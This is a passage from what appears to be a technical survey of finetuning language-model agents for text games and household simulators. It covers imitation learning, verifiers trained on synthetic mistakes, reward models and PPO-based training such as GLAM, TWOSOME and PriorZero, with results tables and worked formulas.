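The table leaves out GPT-2 without transcripts, whose commands the games couldn't parse. Finetuning on a fifth of the transcripts recovered most of the full score, which suggests that the model quickly learned the conventions that text adventures share, such as short commands beginning with "examine" or "take". When Yao and colleagues included transcripts from eight of the test games, the largest improvements were in other games. They ran each of these variations only once, so small differences mean little.

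Learning the conventions of one genre also has limits. Micheli and Fleuret found that CALM couldn't produce valid actions in ALFWorld. ALFWorld is also a text game about handling objects in rooms, but its commands follow their own fixed format.

### Reasoning before acting

Many recent demonstrations include written reasoning before each action, and imitation trains the model on both. To find out what such training improves, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, compared the action a model gave after reasoning with the one it gave when forced to answer immediately, at several points during finetuning.

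The model improved in parallel with and without reasoning, so reasoning kept helping but its advantage didn't grow. When Liu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a passage that supported a different action, later versions of the model more often ignored the passage and kept the action that the prompt suggested. Training on reasoned demonstrations therefore also improves the scores from a likelihood scorer, which uses an action's probability without generating any reasoning first.

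Liu and colleagues were concerned that a model that goes straight from the prompt to the action may be relying on patterns that don't hold in new tasks. They therefore ignored the loss on the action tokens in a random 30% of the training examples, so that the model learned only the reasoning from those. The scores for Qwen3-8B run from 0 to 1. BFCL is a test of function calls.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
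|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Action loss ignored in 30% of examples | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Action loss ignored in 50% of examples | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

Supervising fewer actions helped in most combinations of model and environment, but ignoring half of the actions left Qwen3-8B slightly worse than ordinary imitation on ScienceWorld. The improvement there is small in any case, and it starts from a score of 0.25, so demonstrations alone hadn't made this model good at ScienceWorld. An agent needs to see some actions to learn the simulator's commands, but apparently not in every example.

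### Mistakes written by a language model

Demonstrations contain only correct actions, so a model trained to imitate them learns what to do in each recorded situation but gets no examples of plausible wrong actions. A verifier needs examples of both correct and wrong actions. Golchha and colleagues took their wrong commands from the simulator's lists of valid actions. Singhi and colleagues had a language model generate them for VEGAS, their household agent with a verifier.

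The policy, which proposes actions, is Qwen2.5-VL-3B finetuned on successful demonstrations to which OpenAI's o3 had added a written reason for every action. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has three billion weights and reads images and text.

Next, o3 rewrote each successful demonstration as a failed one, keeping the same instruction but adding a mistake somewhere in the middle. For every action in both versions, it also explained whether the action was correct and ended the explanation with a yes or a no.

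Finally, Singhi and colleagues drew equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions from this collection and finetuned a second copy of the same small model on them to produce the explanation and the verdict. The verifier's training data came from about 6,500 successful demonstrations for ALFRED and about 4,500 for LangR.

The prompt for inventing mistakes specifies errors that an agent is likely to make, such as bringing an orange instead of an apple, turning on the tap after taking the object out of the sink, or doing only half of the task. The agent in the story mustn't know that it is wrong, so its reasoning has to sound sincere. The prompt also includes a warning that a different object isn't always a mistake. If the instruction is for a lamp, either a desk lamp or a floor lamp will do.

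In one synthetic mistake, the instruction is to move a cleanser to the black table, but the agent decides to move a bowl instead. It first goes to the kitchen counter, which o3 labels correct because a cleanser could be there. It then picks up the bowl, which o3 labels incorrect. o3 labels each action by whether it advances the instructed task, regardless of the agent's intent.

The verdicts aren't always consistent. In another invented failure, the agent has missed the tennis racket it needs and goes looking for the lamp. In a third, the agent is holding a wine bottle instead of a vase and goes looking for a table. The lamp search gets a yes and the table search gets a no, although the task requires both searches and each follows an uncorrected mistake.

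Synthetic mistakes can also break only the rules that o3 learned in training, finds in the prompt or infers from the successful demonstration. The prompt mentions, for instance, that an agent must "find" an object before handling it. If a simulator has a rule that appears in none of these sources, such as ScienceWorld's penalty for focusing on the wrong object, o3 would probably not write a mistake that breaks it. The method is therefore likely to work worst in simulators with unusual rules.

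### What the verifier added

At test time, the verifier scores each of the policy's 16 proposals by its share of yes verdicts. LangR has 800 test instructions in eight groups, all of which differ in some way from the training instructions. EB-ALFRED is a version of ALFRED with 300 test tasks in six groups. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| System | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
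| Finetuned policy alone | 65 | 44 |
| With the off-the-shelf verifier | 64 | 44 |
| With the finetuned verifier | 71 | 49 |

The off-the-shelf verifier is the same three-billion-weight model before finetuning. Using it made no difference, so proposing 16 actions and choosing among them isn't useful by itself. Singhi and colleagues found the same when they replaced the small Qwen model with Gemma-3-4B as both policy and verifier. The policy scored 48% on EB-ALFRED both alone and with the off-the-shelf verifier, and 51% with the finetuned verifier.

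The gains varied by type of task. On LangR, success at rearranging three objects rose from 64% to 82%, though the policy had trained only on tasks with two. On EB-ALFRED, the Qwen verifier raised success on the longest tasks from 22% to 34% but lowered it from 48% to 41% on tasks that describe objects by their appearance. Each of these two groups has only 50 tasks, so the drop may be due to chance.

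Singhi and colleagues print examples in which the verifier catches two kinds of mistakes. The first kind can be recognized from common knowledge. When asked to fetch a sports object, the policy proposed picking up a sponge, and the verifier rejected it. The second kind depends on the dataset's conventions. When told to move a book to the "large comfortable lounging spot", the policy went looking for an armchair, and the verifier rejected this on the grounds that the phrase meant the sofa. An armchair is a reasonable reading in ordinary English, so the verifier had learned how the dataset uses the phrase. Singhi and colleagues don't count how often each kind occurs, so the improvement from finetuning can't be attributed to the simulator's peculiarities alone.

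The verifier also helped models it had not trained with. On EB-ALFRED, it raised the score of an off-the-shelf Qwen policy with 72 billion weights from 30% to 38%, and that of an off-the-shelf InternVL policy with 38 billion from 24% to 35%. This is useful when the larger model can't be finetuned. But the finetuned policy with 3 billion weights scored 44% without a verifier, so finetuning the policy first helps more when that is possible.

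A verifier can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. Singhi and colleagues used o3 to judge how often at least one proposal was correct on LangR, and found 68% with two proposals, 79% with four and 89% with ten. Even with ten proposals, a perfect verifier would have had no correct action to choose in about 11% of steps.

One baseline for the verifier was a simple vote, in which the policy proposes many more actions and the agent takes the most common one. With the same number of model calls, the verifier did better than the vote on EB-ALFRED, and its lead grew with more computation. The vote improved as the policy proposed more actions, but more slowly than the verifier.

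When Qwen-3-VL-8B, a much cheaper model, wrote the mistakes and verdicts instead of o3, the resulting verifier brought the LangR score to 69%. The verifier trained on o3's data brought it to 71%, and the score without a verifier was 65%. A single unverified proposal takes 3 seconds, while four proposals take 5 and eight take 6 when each gets five verdicts. Eight proposals require 48 calls at each step, so someone with limited hardware would wait longer or pay for those calls.

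Removing the images from the verifier's input had little effect. The verifier scored 71% on LangR with or without them, and its score on EB-ALFRED fell from 49% to 47.5%. The policy's written reasoning describes what the agent sees, so the verifier still got much of that information as text. This result is relevant to text simulators, where a verifier has only text.

### Other sources of wrong actions

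Several recent projects collect wrong actions without having a language model invent them. In ALFWorld, *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) took 21,031 situations from correct demonstrations, picked eight other admissible actions at random in each, and carried out all nine, which gave 189,279 examples of an action and its real result. The model also writes an explanation of why the demonstrated action is better than the others. Unlike the stories o3 wrote, these results come from the simulator, so they reflect any odd rules it has. But a random admissible action is often an obvious mistake, and training on obvious mistakes does little to improve a scorer.

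Other methods train on the agent's own mistakes. *Agentic Critical Training* samples an action from the pretrained model at each step of a demonstration, discards it if it matches the demonstrated one, and trains the model to pick the demonstrated action over the sampled one. Doing this before ordinary imitation training improved two open models, with seven and eight billion weights, on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The method always treats the demonstrated action as better, even when both work equally well.

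*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) has a stronger model mark every action in the agent's own attempts. If it marks an action as wrong, the training example keeps that action in the history and trains the agent to write a criticism of it, followed by the action it should have taken. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) starts from failed attempts and looks for steps where a stronger model suggests an action it considers better. It then lets the agent continue from the suggested action to check whether the task succeeds, and trains only on steps where it does. This avoids assuming that the stronger model is right, but requires many more simulator runs.

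Realistic mistakes are harder to invent for robot movements than for commands. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) reports that synthetic wrong actions often produce unrealistic motions. It instead trains its verifier by contrastive learning, as Golchha and colleagues trained their ranker.

### Finetuning a judge of situations

A language model can also help an agent without scoring its actions at all. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, show a model two observations and ask which is closer to the goal. From many such answers they train a reward model, which gives each observation *o* a number *r*(*o*) so that

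P(*o*₁ is preferred to *o*₂) = exp(*r*(*o*₁)) / (exp(*r*(*o*₁)) + exp(*r*(*o*₂)))

If two observations have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the model's probability of choosing the first is 73%. A separate agent then learns to act by reinforcement learning on these rewards.

Off-the-shelf models did this better than they chose actions. When GPT-4o chose actions directly, it matched this method only on a set of web tasks whose actions are close to ordinary language. It did worse in the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and control of a simulated robot arm. Klissarov and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the models don't know how unfamiliar environments behave. The models were poor at telling the real next observation from a random one when given a situation and an action, and equally poor at telling the real action from a random one.

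In one robot-arm task, in which the arm sweeps an object into a hole, the agent succeeded only 15% of the time even with the reward method. PaliGemma, the model that judged the images, predicted captions for them badly, which suggested that it couldn't interpret them. Klissarov and colleagues had GPT-4o write captions for images from the task and finetuned PaliGemma to predict them. A few passes over about 100 captioned images substantially improved the agent's success rate. PaliGemma's scores on general tests of reasoning about images fell only slightly, except for one that rose.

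They also finetuned PaliGemma to choose the arm's movements directly by imitating an expert. This can reach a higher success rate than the reward method, but it took thousands of passes over the data, and the model lost nearly all of its general abilities whenever its success rate rose by a large amount. The captions only taught PaliGemma to describe the scene, which was close to what it could already do, whereas the movements used a new set of codes that replaced some of its rarest tokens.

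## Finetuning on reward from the environment

Demonstrations have to come from a person, a script or a stronger model that can already solve the task, whereas learning from reward only requires a simulator that can detect success. Reward also reflects the simulator's rules, so an action scorer trained on it can learn quirks that nobody described in a prompt. However, learning from reward takes a lot of trial and error.

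### How a scorer learns from reward

A likelihood scorer is already a policy if the agent samples commands from a softmax over their scores, so it needs only a training signal to learn from reward. Carta and colleagues built GLAM by adding a value estimate to the language model Flan-T5 and training the whole model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

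At the start of each PPO round, the agent plays with its current weights. In GLAM, it plays 40 steps in each of 32 copies of the game, or 1,280 steps per round.

The algorithm then works out which commands turned out better than expected. For this it needs a value *V*(*s*), an estimate of the total reward that will follow from situation *s*. GLAM gets the estimate from a small network attached to Flan-T5's final layer. In its simplest form, the advantage of a command is

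*A* = *r* + *γ* × *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the new situation and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the value was 0.4 before a command and 0.6 after it, the command earned no reward, and *γ* is 0.99. The advantage is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.19, so the command improved the agent's prospects.

Finally, the algorithm changes the weights to make commands with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If *ρ* is a command's new share divided by its old share, the algorithm maximises the average of

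min(*ρ* × *A*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *c*, 1 + *c*) × *A*)

where "clip" keeps *ρ* between the two limits and *c* is 0.2 in GLAM. If the command in the example had a share of 0.30, the objective grows until the share reaches 0.36 and then stays flat. One lucky episode therefore can't change the policy very much. The algorithm also trains the value network to predict the rewards that really followed, and then the next round begins.

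Imitation is roughly the special case where every recorded command has an advantage of 1. With reward, the agent learns from commands it chose itself, and training lowers the scores of the bad ones.

PPO discards each round's games after using them. *SAC-GLAM* (2024) scores commands in the same way but keeps old games and reuses them, and it relabels failed attempts with goals they happened to achieve. For example, if an agent looking for a red ball ends up beside a blue key, its attempt becomes a successful example of going to a blue key.

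Training on whole commands also leaves it unclear which words should get the credit. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan et al., 2024) gives the example of three commands that differ only in the last word, such as "walk to kitchen". Only the probability of "kitchen" after "walk to" needs to rise, but an update to the whole command's probability may raise "walk" instead. The softmax partly solves this, because words shared by every command on the list cancel out. If only some of the commands start with "walk", though, raising its probability also helps the other walking commands.

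Another option is to treat each token as a separate action, but the usual discounting of later rewards then gives a command's earlier tokens less credit than its later ones. With a discount of 0.95 per token, the first token of a five-token command gets credit for only 81% of the reward, and the last token gets credit for all of it. Wen and colleagues apply the discount only between commands, so every token of a command has the same target. They report faster learning than whole-command training in Overcooked and VirtualHome. Their method also works without a list of actions, which they tested by having the model write data-science code.

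### A grid world and its six commands

Carta and colleagues trained a 780-million-weight Flan-T5 on five types of task in BabyAI-Text, such as going to an object, putting one object next to another and unlocking a door. The prompt contains the six commands, the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions. The agent earns a reward only when it finishes the task, and the reward is smaller the longer it takes.

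Before training, the model succeeded in 11% of episodes, compared with 15% for an agent that chose at random. With training, it reached 80% after about 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A DRRN, the kind of agent Golchha and colleagues used as their Explorer, was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps, as was an agent with Flan-T5's architecture in which only the word embeddings were pretrained.

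Pretraining therefore helped a great deal, although the pretrained model's first rankings were worse than useless. Carta and colleagues tracked the model's probabilities during training, and these suggest why. From the start, Flan-T5 gave most of its probability to commands that suited the type of task, such as moving and turning when the goal was to reach an object. It often chose the wrong direction, and on one test prompt it was confidently wrong, but fewer than 100 rounds of training corrected this. A model can thus have knowledge that makes learning fast even when its zero-shot success rate is no better than chance.

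The trained model's average success rate of 89% in the final test somewhat overstates its performance across task types. The model had found no reliable way to unlock doors, and it succeeded in only about 20% of the tasks that require doing two things in order. Even if it had been perfect on the other four types, its average with all five types weighted equally would have been about 84%. Carta and colleagues explain that easy tasks finish sooner and so make up more of the episodes they count.

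In one experiment, they gave the environment an idiosyncratic rule by swapping the meanings of two commands, so that "turn left" turned the agent right and "turn right" turned it left. General knowledge could not predict this rule, and the usual meanings of the commands suggest the opposite. The model did worse at the very beginning of training, but then learned about as fast as it had with the normal commands. They ran the test twice, on the simplest type of task, and the agent encountered the rule many times in every episode. An agent has far fewer chances to learn a rule that matters once per episode, like the one for the "focus on" command in ScienceWorld.

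Carta and colleagues also compared learning from reward with imitation on the task of going to an object, using 400,000 steps of each. The model that learned from reward succeeded in 82% of episodes. A model that imitated a perfect bot reached 73%, and one that imitated the reward-trained model reached 69%. The perfect bot's recordings contain no examples of recovering from a mistake, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the imitators made a single pass over their data at a learning rate 500 times as high, and better tuning might have closed the gap.

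The trained model handled new objects well but not new commands. The table gives success rates in percent when Carta and colleagues changed the wording after training.

| Change in wording | Trained | Untrained | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All task types, no change | 89 | 11 | 15 |
| Unfamiliar names for objects | 87 | 9 | 15 |
| Invented words for objects and colours | 88 | 11 | 15 |
| Synonyms for the commands | 12 | 2 | 15 |
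| Going to an object, no change | 82 | 27 | 30 |
| Going to an object, commands in French | 15 | 26 | 30 |
| Going to an object, everything in French | 2 | 3 | 30 |

The synonyms were close, such as "move ahead" for "go forward" and "take" for "pick up". The trained model still beat the untrained one, and Carta and colleagues conclude from this that learning a command also helps with its synonyms. But choosing at random did slightly better than both, so what the model learned about the synonyms was of no practical use.

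Training doesn't explain the failure in French, since the untrained model did just as badly. When only the commands were in French, though, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. A policy can score below random choice if it has a strong, wrong preference and repeats one command until time runs out, while a random agent sometimes reaches the target by chance.

### Kitchens and living rooms

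Tan and colleagues' system, TWOSOME, applied the same idea to a larger model, LLaMA-7B, and to commands with more meaning than "turn left". It freezes the language model and trains only the LoRA matrices and a small value network. The LoRA matrices initially add nothing to the model's output, so the agent's first policy is exactly the pretrained model's. Reusing a round's games for several updates made training unstable, so they use each game once. TWOSOME fits on one 40-gigabyte graphics card, whereas GLAM's much smaller model needed eight 80-gigabyte cards.

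In Overcooked, the agent gets a reward of 0.2 for chopping a correct ingredient and 1 for delivering the right dish, with small penalties for wrong deliveries and wasted time. In VirtualHome, it gets a reward only when it finishes the task. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Small agent trained from scratch | LLaMA untrained | LLaMA trained on raw scores | LLaMA trained on scores per word |
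|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heating a pancake | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snacks in front of the TV | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The untrained model's results vary by task, much as one would expect from a model relying on general knowledge. It usually manages to heat a pancake, which follows an ordinary routine. It never succeeds at the lettuce salad, which involves two cutting boards that hold one item each and an onion that the recipe doesn't need.

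The figures of 0.67 have a standard deviation of 0.47, which fits two runs that always succeeded and one that never did. Training on raw scores started quickly but then collapsed suddenly in three of the four tasks. With raw scores, an agent may rarely try a long command. Before training, it would try the cutting-board command in the second kitchen only about once in 900 draws. Dividing by the number of tokens also eventually led to perfect scores, but in the two kitchens it took longer than dividing by the number of words. Length normalisation seems to matter for a scorer that learns from reward mostly because it determines what the agent tries.

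The language model learned the task in the first kitchen in about 10,000 steps and the task in the second in about 80,000. The small agent needed more than 500,000 steps for the second kitchen and ended up with less efficient routes. In VirtualHome, the small agent learned nothing until Tan and colleagues removed the irrelevant commands from its list.

They then tested the trained agents on eight VirtualHome tasks not used in training. In four of these, the agent heated cheese, a hamburger, an apple pie or a pizza instead of the pancake, and training raised success from 64–85% to 100%. Success rose from 65% to 100% at washing a plate and from 35% to 100% at laundry. These two tasks have the same structure as heating food, in that the agent puts something into a machine.

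The last two tests tried each agent on the other's training task. The agent trained on the TV task heated the pancake in 77% of attempts, against 66% for the untrained model. The agent trained on the pancake task completed the TV task in 97% of attempts, against 4% for the untrained model. The second gain probably overstates the effect of training. The same untrained model completed the TV task in 45% of attempts in the main comparison, so something other than training must differ between that comparison and this test.

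### What reward training costs

Finetuning can damage abilities that the environment doesn't use. Tan and colleagues checked for this with four general tests. Accuracy on three of them, which cover science questions and everyday reasoning, stayed the same or rose by one point. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it fell from 33% to 32% for one finetuned model and to 30% for the other. They conclude that there is no significant loss. But MMLU has four options per question, so LLaMA started only 8 points above guessing, and its score could not have fallen much even if finetuning had done a lot of damage.

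Tasks that contradict ordinary knowledge may do more harm. *CFA* (2026) measured forgetting in text-only models after reinforcement learning on a single task and found that most forgot little. But when the task was arithmetic with redefined symbols, the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 25.5 to 13.8. Training on questions whose answer was always "D" made a model favour "D" on other tests. A simulator with strange rules requires the same kind of unlearning, whereas Tan and colleagues' household tasks mostly follow common sense.

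Finetuning on reward also takes a lot of computation. Tan and colleagues concede that training a small agent from scratch takes much less time and computation than finetuning a language model. Their small agent needed more steps, but each step took almost no computation. Carta and colleagues used almost 19,000 hours of graphics-card time on a world with six commands. *TSRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point than imitation does, but typically needs much more interaction because the reward is rare and late.

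Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, avoid most of this cost by leaving the language model alone. The frozen model proposes a handful of commands, and a separate, much smaller network learns *Q*(*a*), the reward that each command leads to. As the number of proposals grows, the chance of choosing a command approaches

share of *a* = P(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / *α*) / (sum of the same product over all commands)

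where P(*a*) is the language model's probability and *α* sets how much the learned values count. Take two commands with invented probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, learned values of 0.2 and 0.9, and an *α* of 0.25. The products are 1.34 and 3.66, so the agent picks the command that the language model thought unlikely 73% of the time. The formula has the same form as the one in EARN, with a trained network in place of stored credits.

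Yan and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld and Overcooked. When the network learned from recorded games, the language model's proposals cut the number of samples it needed by more than 90%. As with JitRL, though, the agent can't choose a command that the language model doesn't propose.

### Search with a language model that keeps learning

GLAM's episodes take place in a single room, but a text adventure can run for hundreds of steps and award few points. In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model directly with PPO on the Jericho game *Detective*, and its score stayed low. A model trained this way has to learn which commands work, how to explore and what each situation is worth from a few scattered rewards.

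PriorZero gives part of this job to a separate world model. Before each move, the agent runs a tree search inside it. Unlike the search that Shi and colleagues ran with a frozen GPT-3.5, it doesn't have to replay the real game. The language model, Qwen2.5 with three billion weights, writes a neutral description of the situation and then scores each valid command by its average log-probability per token. Its opinion enters the search only at the root, the agent's current position:

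P(*a*) = (1 − *α*) × P_world(*a*) + *α* × P_language(*a*)

with *α* set to 0.5. At every later position in the tree, the search uses the world model's probabilities alone. Those positions exist only as vectors, so there is no text for a language model to read.

In one recorded game, the agent keeps walking north into an empty closet and back out, though the way forward is west. The world model gives north 59% and west 24%, while the language model gives north 2% and west 95%. Their mixture gives north 31% and west 60%, so the search concentrates on going west.

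After a warm-up, training alternates between 2,000 updates to the world model and 200 to the language model. The language model learns by PPO, with a penalty for predictions that move far from those of its original weights. Its advantage is the real reward over the next few steps, plus the world model's estimate of the reward after that, minus the world model's estimate of the reward from the starting situation. This gives a useful signal even when no points arrive for a long time.

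Xiong and colleagues tested what happens without the alternation. A frozen language model helped early on, especially in the difficult game *Zork I*, but the agent's scores then levelled off. They were poor even in *Detective*, because the model's guidance no longer suited what the agent needed. When the language model was finetuned from the start, it was trained on the random estimates of an untrained world model. That version was mediocre in *Detective* and collapsed in *Zork I*. They ran each failed version only once, but a collapse is less likely to be due to chance than a small difference.

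They also trained PriorZero on 18 levels of BabyAI, using a language model with seven billion weights. PriorZero averaged a reward of 0.82, against 0.79 for the same search without a language model. These numbers aren't comparable with GLAM's, because the agent here chooses among commands such as "go to red ball 1" instead of single turns and steps.

Much of the gain comes from one level, whose instructions describe objects by their location, such as "next to" something. PriorZero scored 0.96 there, and the search without a language model scored 0. That level alone would raise an average over 18 levels by 0.05, more than the whole gap of 0.03. Xiong and colleagues also report gains of 5 to 13 points on several other levels, so their averages and level-by-level results aren't quite consistent. This may be because the averages come from three runs and the separate levels from two. The language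 model clearly helped with understanding one kind of instruction, and helped modestly elsewhere.

Without the search, the trained language model scored close to 0 on five levels that require several steps in order, where the full system scored at least 0.90. Training also still took a lot of compute. A 50,000-step run on a single Jericho game took about 35 hours on four high-end graphics cards.

### When finetuning makes an agent worse

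Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that finetuning on reward did harm. They tested agents on tidying tasks in TextWorld and on Jericho games, including *Zork I*. Each agent uses a language model (ALBERT or RoBERTa) to turn observations and commands into vectors, and a new network learns to score the vectors. They trained either the new network alone, with the language model frozen, or both on reward.

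Agents with frozen models learned faster than agents with finetuned models, which scored substantially lower during training and didn't settle at a high score. Agents with frozen models also handled new objects better than agents with simpler text encoders. On tidying games of medium difficulty, an agent with frozen ALBERT scored 0.66 with familiar objects and 0.65 with new ones. An agent whose encoder turned text into random vectors scored 0.58 with familiar objects and 0.15 with new ones.

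Gruppi and colleagues blame "semantic degeneration", in which a model loses the word meanings it learned in pretraining. After finetuning on *Zork I*, the vector for "bloody axe" had moved towards the one for "kitchen", because the two appear together at a point where the agent earns a reward. A second problem they describe is that finetuning keeps changing the language model's vectors while the scoring network is learning to interpret them, so the same observation gets a different vector from one episode to the next.

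This seems to contradict GLAM and TWOSOME, where finetuned models did far better than untrained ones. But those systems score commands with the language model's own word predictions, which are already sensible before training. Carta and colleagues tested a design closer to Gruppi and colleagues', keeping Flan-T5's pretrained weights but replacing its word predictions with a new output layer. For about 250,000 steps, that version did no better than networks without pretraining, and by then their ordinary version had mastered most of its tasks.

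The size of the updates matters too. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) trained a small text encoder on a grid world described in words, for a different purpose, to estimate how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Training was stable with LoRA but collapsed when finetuning changed the last two layers or the whole encoder, though a different learning rate might have prevented this. GLAM successfully finetuned every weight, but it used a very low learning rate, and PPO limits how far each round can move the policy. Gruppi and colleagues' agents learned from the gap between predicted and actual reward, as the DRRN does, and that method has no such limit.

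PriorZero's collapse suggests another possible cause, since in both cases an untrained network supplied the language model's training signal, which was mostly noise early on. Gruppi and colleagues' tidying agents also had at most 5,000 steps to recover from a bad start, compared with 1.5 million for GLAM. Their result is good evidence that careless finetuning is worse than no finetuning, but it doesn't show that a frozen model is best. The frozen models in PriorZero's tests levelled off below the version that kept learning, and Gruppi and colleagues suggest that better ways of finetuning may preserve what a model knows.

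The studies agree on the effect of rewording. Gruppi and colleagues paraphrased the games' text or replaced words with synonyms after training. The agent with a frozen RoBERTa model kept its score, while the agent with a finetuned model lost points in *Zork I*, much as Flan-T5 did when its commands changed. Tan and colleagues did not test rewording in their eight new tasks, which changed the objects and goals but kept the same style of command.
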